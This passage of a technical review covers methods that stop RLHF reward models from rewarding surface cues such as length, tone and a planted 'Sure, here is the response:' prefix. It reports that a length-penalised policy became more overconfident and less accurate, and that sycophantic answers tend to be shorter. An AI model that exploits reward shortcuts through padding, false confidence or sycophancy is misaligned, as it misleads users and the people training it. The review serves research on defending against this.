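The gains may also come partly from giving less weight to mislabeled pairs. The second term of the formula counts every rewrite with a negative margin, even if the model already ranked the original pair wrongly, so such a pair loses weight even when the rewrite changes nothing. Some of these pairs will have wrong labels. Reweighting by the original pair's margin, without any rewrites, would test this explanation.

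All these gains are on benchmarks. *DynaCF* lists reward models in interactive training as untested, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

### Several cues in one objective

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to suppress several known cues together. Their method is called PRISM, but it has no connection with the dataset of that name. The theory behind it treats surface changes, such as lengthening an answer or making its tone more positive, as a mathematical group, which means that one can combine the changes and exactly undo each of them. To compare two answers regardless of such changes, it averages a similarity measure $\kappa$ over all versions of both:

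$$\mathcal{K}(y^+, y^-) = \int\!\!\int \kappa(g y^+, g' y^-)\, d\mu(g)\, d\mu(g')$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are surface changes, and $\mu$ gives them equal weight. In a toy case, the answers are numbers and the only change is to flip the sign. Replacing $a$ with $-a$ doesn't change the average of $\kappa(a,b)$, $\kappa(-a,b)$, $\kappa(a,-b)$ and $\kappa(-a,-b)$, because this only reorders the four terms. Nobody can list every version of a real answer, but Ye and colleagues prove that a finite number of random features can approximate the average.

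Real edits fit this theory only loosely, since shortening a lengthened answer rarely restores the original. The training objective itself is simpler. For each cue $j$, a feature $\Phi_j$ measures how much of the cue an answer has. It can be a token count or a language model's rating of the tone. The surface similarity of a pair is

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(x, y^+) - \Phi_j(x, y^-)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

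where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one and $\omega_j$ sets the scale for each cue. $K$ is 1 if the answers match on every cue and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The loss, averaged over pairs, is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ requires the chosen answer to have a larger lead when the two answers look alike. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the current lead is 0.8, a pair with matching surface features affects the weights about 1.8 times as strongly as a pair with very different ones. The model therefore learns more from pairs whose labels the cues can't explain. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a cue within a batch of training answers.

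A token count changes when an answer gets longer, so these practical features vary under surface changes, while the theoretical ones stay constant. The reward itself should become less sensitive to such changes.

Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on several unfamiliar preference datasets and less dependence on shortcuts in the policies they trained. In a survey of 30 repairs, Lamparth and colleagues confirm that Ye and colleagues' method brought correlations with the cues close to zero on test data, but they classify its outcome as undetermined because the policy results don't isolate its effect on answer quality.

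### Rewarding what comes from the prompt

PRISM needs a list of cues. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by rewarding the part of an answer that one can trace to the prompt. It assumes that an answer's representation is the sum of a part that depends on what the prompt asks for and a part, such as style, that doesn't. If so, one should be able to reconstruct the prompt from an answer that addresses it.

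A sparse autoencoder first turns the answer into a list of features, $u$, with 192 of them active. A linear decoder then uses $u$ to predict $h_x$, the representation of the prompt inside Llama 3 8B. The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Most of these came from different language models, so that the habits of any one writer would tend to average out. An answer's score is the squared error of the prediction, and a lower score means a closer match to the prompt:

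$$s(x, y) = \lVert Lu + b - h_x \rVert^2$$

The reward model trains on the usual loss with one addition:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) + k\,[s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)]\big)$$

Training fits $r + ks$ to the preference labels. If training ran to completion, the reward $r$ would equal the ordinary reward minus $ks$, so answers that match the prompt badly would lose points.

The published settings suggest that the method may work more crudely, mainly by filtering the training data. For the model with 9 billion parameters, $k$ is 64,000, so a difference in error of 0.0001 adds 6.4 to the comparison, and differences of 0.005 or more occur. If these figures are all on the same scale, pairs in which the chosen answer matches the prompt better count almost fully, and most other pairs hardly count.

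The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt.

| Section | Ordinary training | RRM | Causal decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37 | 97.21 | 94.69 |
| Chat Hard | 63.37 | 67.98 | 68.86 |
| Safety | 89.73 | 80.95 | 88.24 |
| Reasoning | 82.88 | 91.40 | 89.87 |
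| All pairs | 83.22 | 85.93 | 86.83 |

The gain on Chat Hard is expected if the method works, because many of the wrong answers in Chat Hard respond to a slightly different prompt. The larger gain on Reasoning is harder to explain, since a wrong solution can match the problem as closely as a right one. A difference in authorship between the right and wrong mathematics solutions could contribute. With a 2-billion-parameter model, causal decomposition raised overall accuracy from 72.46% to 74.54%, but RRM reached 75.51%.

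The improvement was smaller in best-of-n selection. When the 9-billion-parameter models each picked from eight answers, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. The selected answers were about 3% shorter. The gain in win rate agrees with the benchmark result but is small enough to be chance.

Lu and colleagues also tested the prompt score. It was higher for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. They see this as a sign that the score adds information missing from the labels. The result also shows that the score alone can't identify the better answer. In the South African example, "Jacob Zuma" would match the question about as well as "Cyril Ramaphosa".

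The reported correlation between the score and length across different answers is almost zero. But half of the rewrites were longer than the originals, and at least three quarters of those must have scored lower. The score may therefore penalise length between versions of the same answer, even though it appears neutral across a whole dataset.

### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever helps it succeed. Because a shortcut also predicts preferences in the training data, this step could in principle push the shortcut into the part that determines the reward.

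Even so, the method did well on a planted shortcut. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, then added it to answers at random in testing. Compared with the same models trained on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for theirs. Without the planted phrase, their method raised accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics data from 83.0% to 85.6%. Policies trained with PPO solved 89.6% of unfamiliar mathematics problems using their reward model and 83.1% using the ordinary one.

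### A length penalty that led to wrong answers

Lamparth and colleagues argue that successfully correcting one bias can push a policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on chat prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. The reward was the score from a recent Skywork reward model minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for every 100 tokens. They averaged the results of four training runs for each value of $\lambda$.

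| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

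The penalty shortened answers as intended and caused no measured harm on multiple-choice questions. But at $\lambda = 8$ the policy got many more open-ended questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. RLHF without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was the cause. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

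Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy dropped its hedging to save tokens, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, but they did not test whether this one did. Average confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the overconfidence comes from additional errors. A penalty that just made the policy's answers worse could produce a similar result. They also didn't measure whether the policy declined to answer more often.

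The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, an interval this wide must come mostly from differences between the four runs. The experiment also covered just one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Why a correction can pass a test and fail in selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published length correction, post-hoc reward calibration (2025). The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length across a dataset, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. On answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

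Best-of-n selection, however, only compares answers to the same prompt. An invented example shows why the difference matters:

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| B | 350 | 3.0 | 0.31 |

The original rewards don't depend on length for either prompt. But prompt B has longer answers and higher rewards, so length and reward have a correlation of 0.98 across all four answers. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line reduces this correlation to zero, but it also gives the shorter answer to each prompt a higher reward.

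Something similar seems to have happened with real reward models. The next table gives the correlation between length and reward among 64 answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 |
| Allen Institute for AI | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 |
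| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 |

After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and in three of them the bias was larger than before. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the same four had a larger bias towards longer answers than before. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards, so the correction adds reward for length.

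The effects on quality were modest. On AlpacaEval, the corrected models' selections won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected models' selections. Two of the five models did significantly worse after correction, and one of these also lost 3.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K. The win rate only partly corrects for answer length, so even the significant differences may partly reflect length.

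Null-space projection did better in the same test. It shrank the bias in all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the selected answers in four, though the fifth won only 46.2% of comparisons. (Fein and Lamparth worked on both that method and this test of it.)

PRISM's correlation penalty may have the same weakness as the length correction, because a training batch also mixes answers to different prompts. Measuring the correlation separately for each prompt would test this.

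### Testing on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a benchmark can miss a correction's effect on a policy. In their proof, they describe each answer by three numbers, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. In the benchmark, the three numbers are unrelated.

In the starting policy's answers, however, length has a correlation of $a$ with confidence and $b$ with quality. If confidence and quality are unrelated, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ raises the averages as follows:

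| | Original reward | Corrected reward | Change due to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $(1+a)/\beta$ | $1/\beta$ | $-a/\beta$ |
| Quality | $(1+b)/\beta$ | $1/\beta$ | $-b/\beta$ |

The correction lowers quality if this policy's longer answers tend to be better ($b > 0$) and raises it if they tend to be padded ($b < 0$). The benchmark results are identical in both cases, because $a$ and $b$ describe the policy's answers, not the benchmark's.

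A benchmark made from the starting policy's own answers would in principle avoid this problem if each answer were weighted by how much training would favour it. But the weighting becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces, so testing the optimised answers directly is safer.

Quality can also improve while another bias grows, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well. Some evidence supports including sycophancy. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore unintentionally favour sycophantic answers.

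The proof defines substitution more broadly than the name suggests, since it counts any change in another spurious feature. In the proof's own example, $a$ is one half, so confidence falls after the correction. Confidence would rise only if $a$ were negative, as it would be if the policy hedged more in its longer answers. Researchers who apply these tests should therefore report whether each bias grew or shrank.

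None of the 30 repairs in the survey came with enough measurements to rule out substitution. Twelve improved the policy's answers but weren't fully checked for other biases, and five made the answers worse in at least one setting. The survey counts a repair as unproven if measurements are missing, so it doesn't show that most repairs cause substitution.

### When a correction removes something people value

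A refusal such as "I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request, so a method that rewards prompt-specific content will tend to mark it down. RRM's accuracy on the Safety section fell by 9 points with the larger model and 14 with the smaller one, although Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to their training setup. They expected the same conflict in their own method, so they switched off its extra term for the 7% of pairs in which the chosen answer matched the prompt much worse than the rejected one. Its Safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points with the larger model and 4.2 with the smaller one.

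Corrections for length carry a similar risk. Lamparth and colleagues describe experiments by Bu and others (2025), who balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The resulting reward model made more than twice as many errors on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. After PPO, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before RLHF. GPT-4o chose this policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and an uncorrected policy's in 45%.

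When a full correction makes answers worse, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying partial ones, such as subtracting a quarter or half of the estimated effect of length. If a partial correction beats no correction, the full one went too far. If none does, the cue probably carried useful information. They didn't run this test on the length correction they re-examined, so it is unclear which explanation applies to the two reward models whose selections got worse.

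Bu and others had more success with a reward model that learned how much length should count for each prompt, instead of removing its influence everywhere. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of an uncorrected policy by 37% to 28%, even though the preferred policy's answers were shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261. That comparison comes from a single training run and doesn't include confidence or sycophancy.
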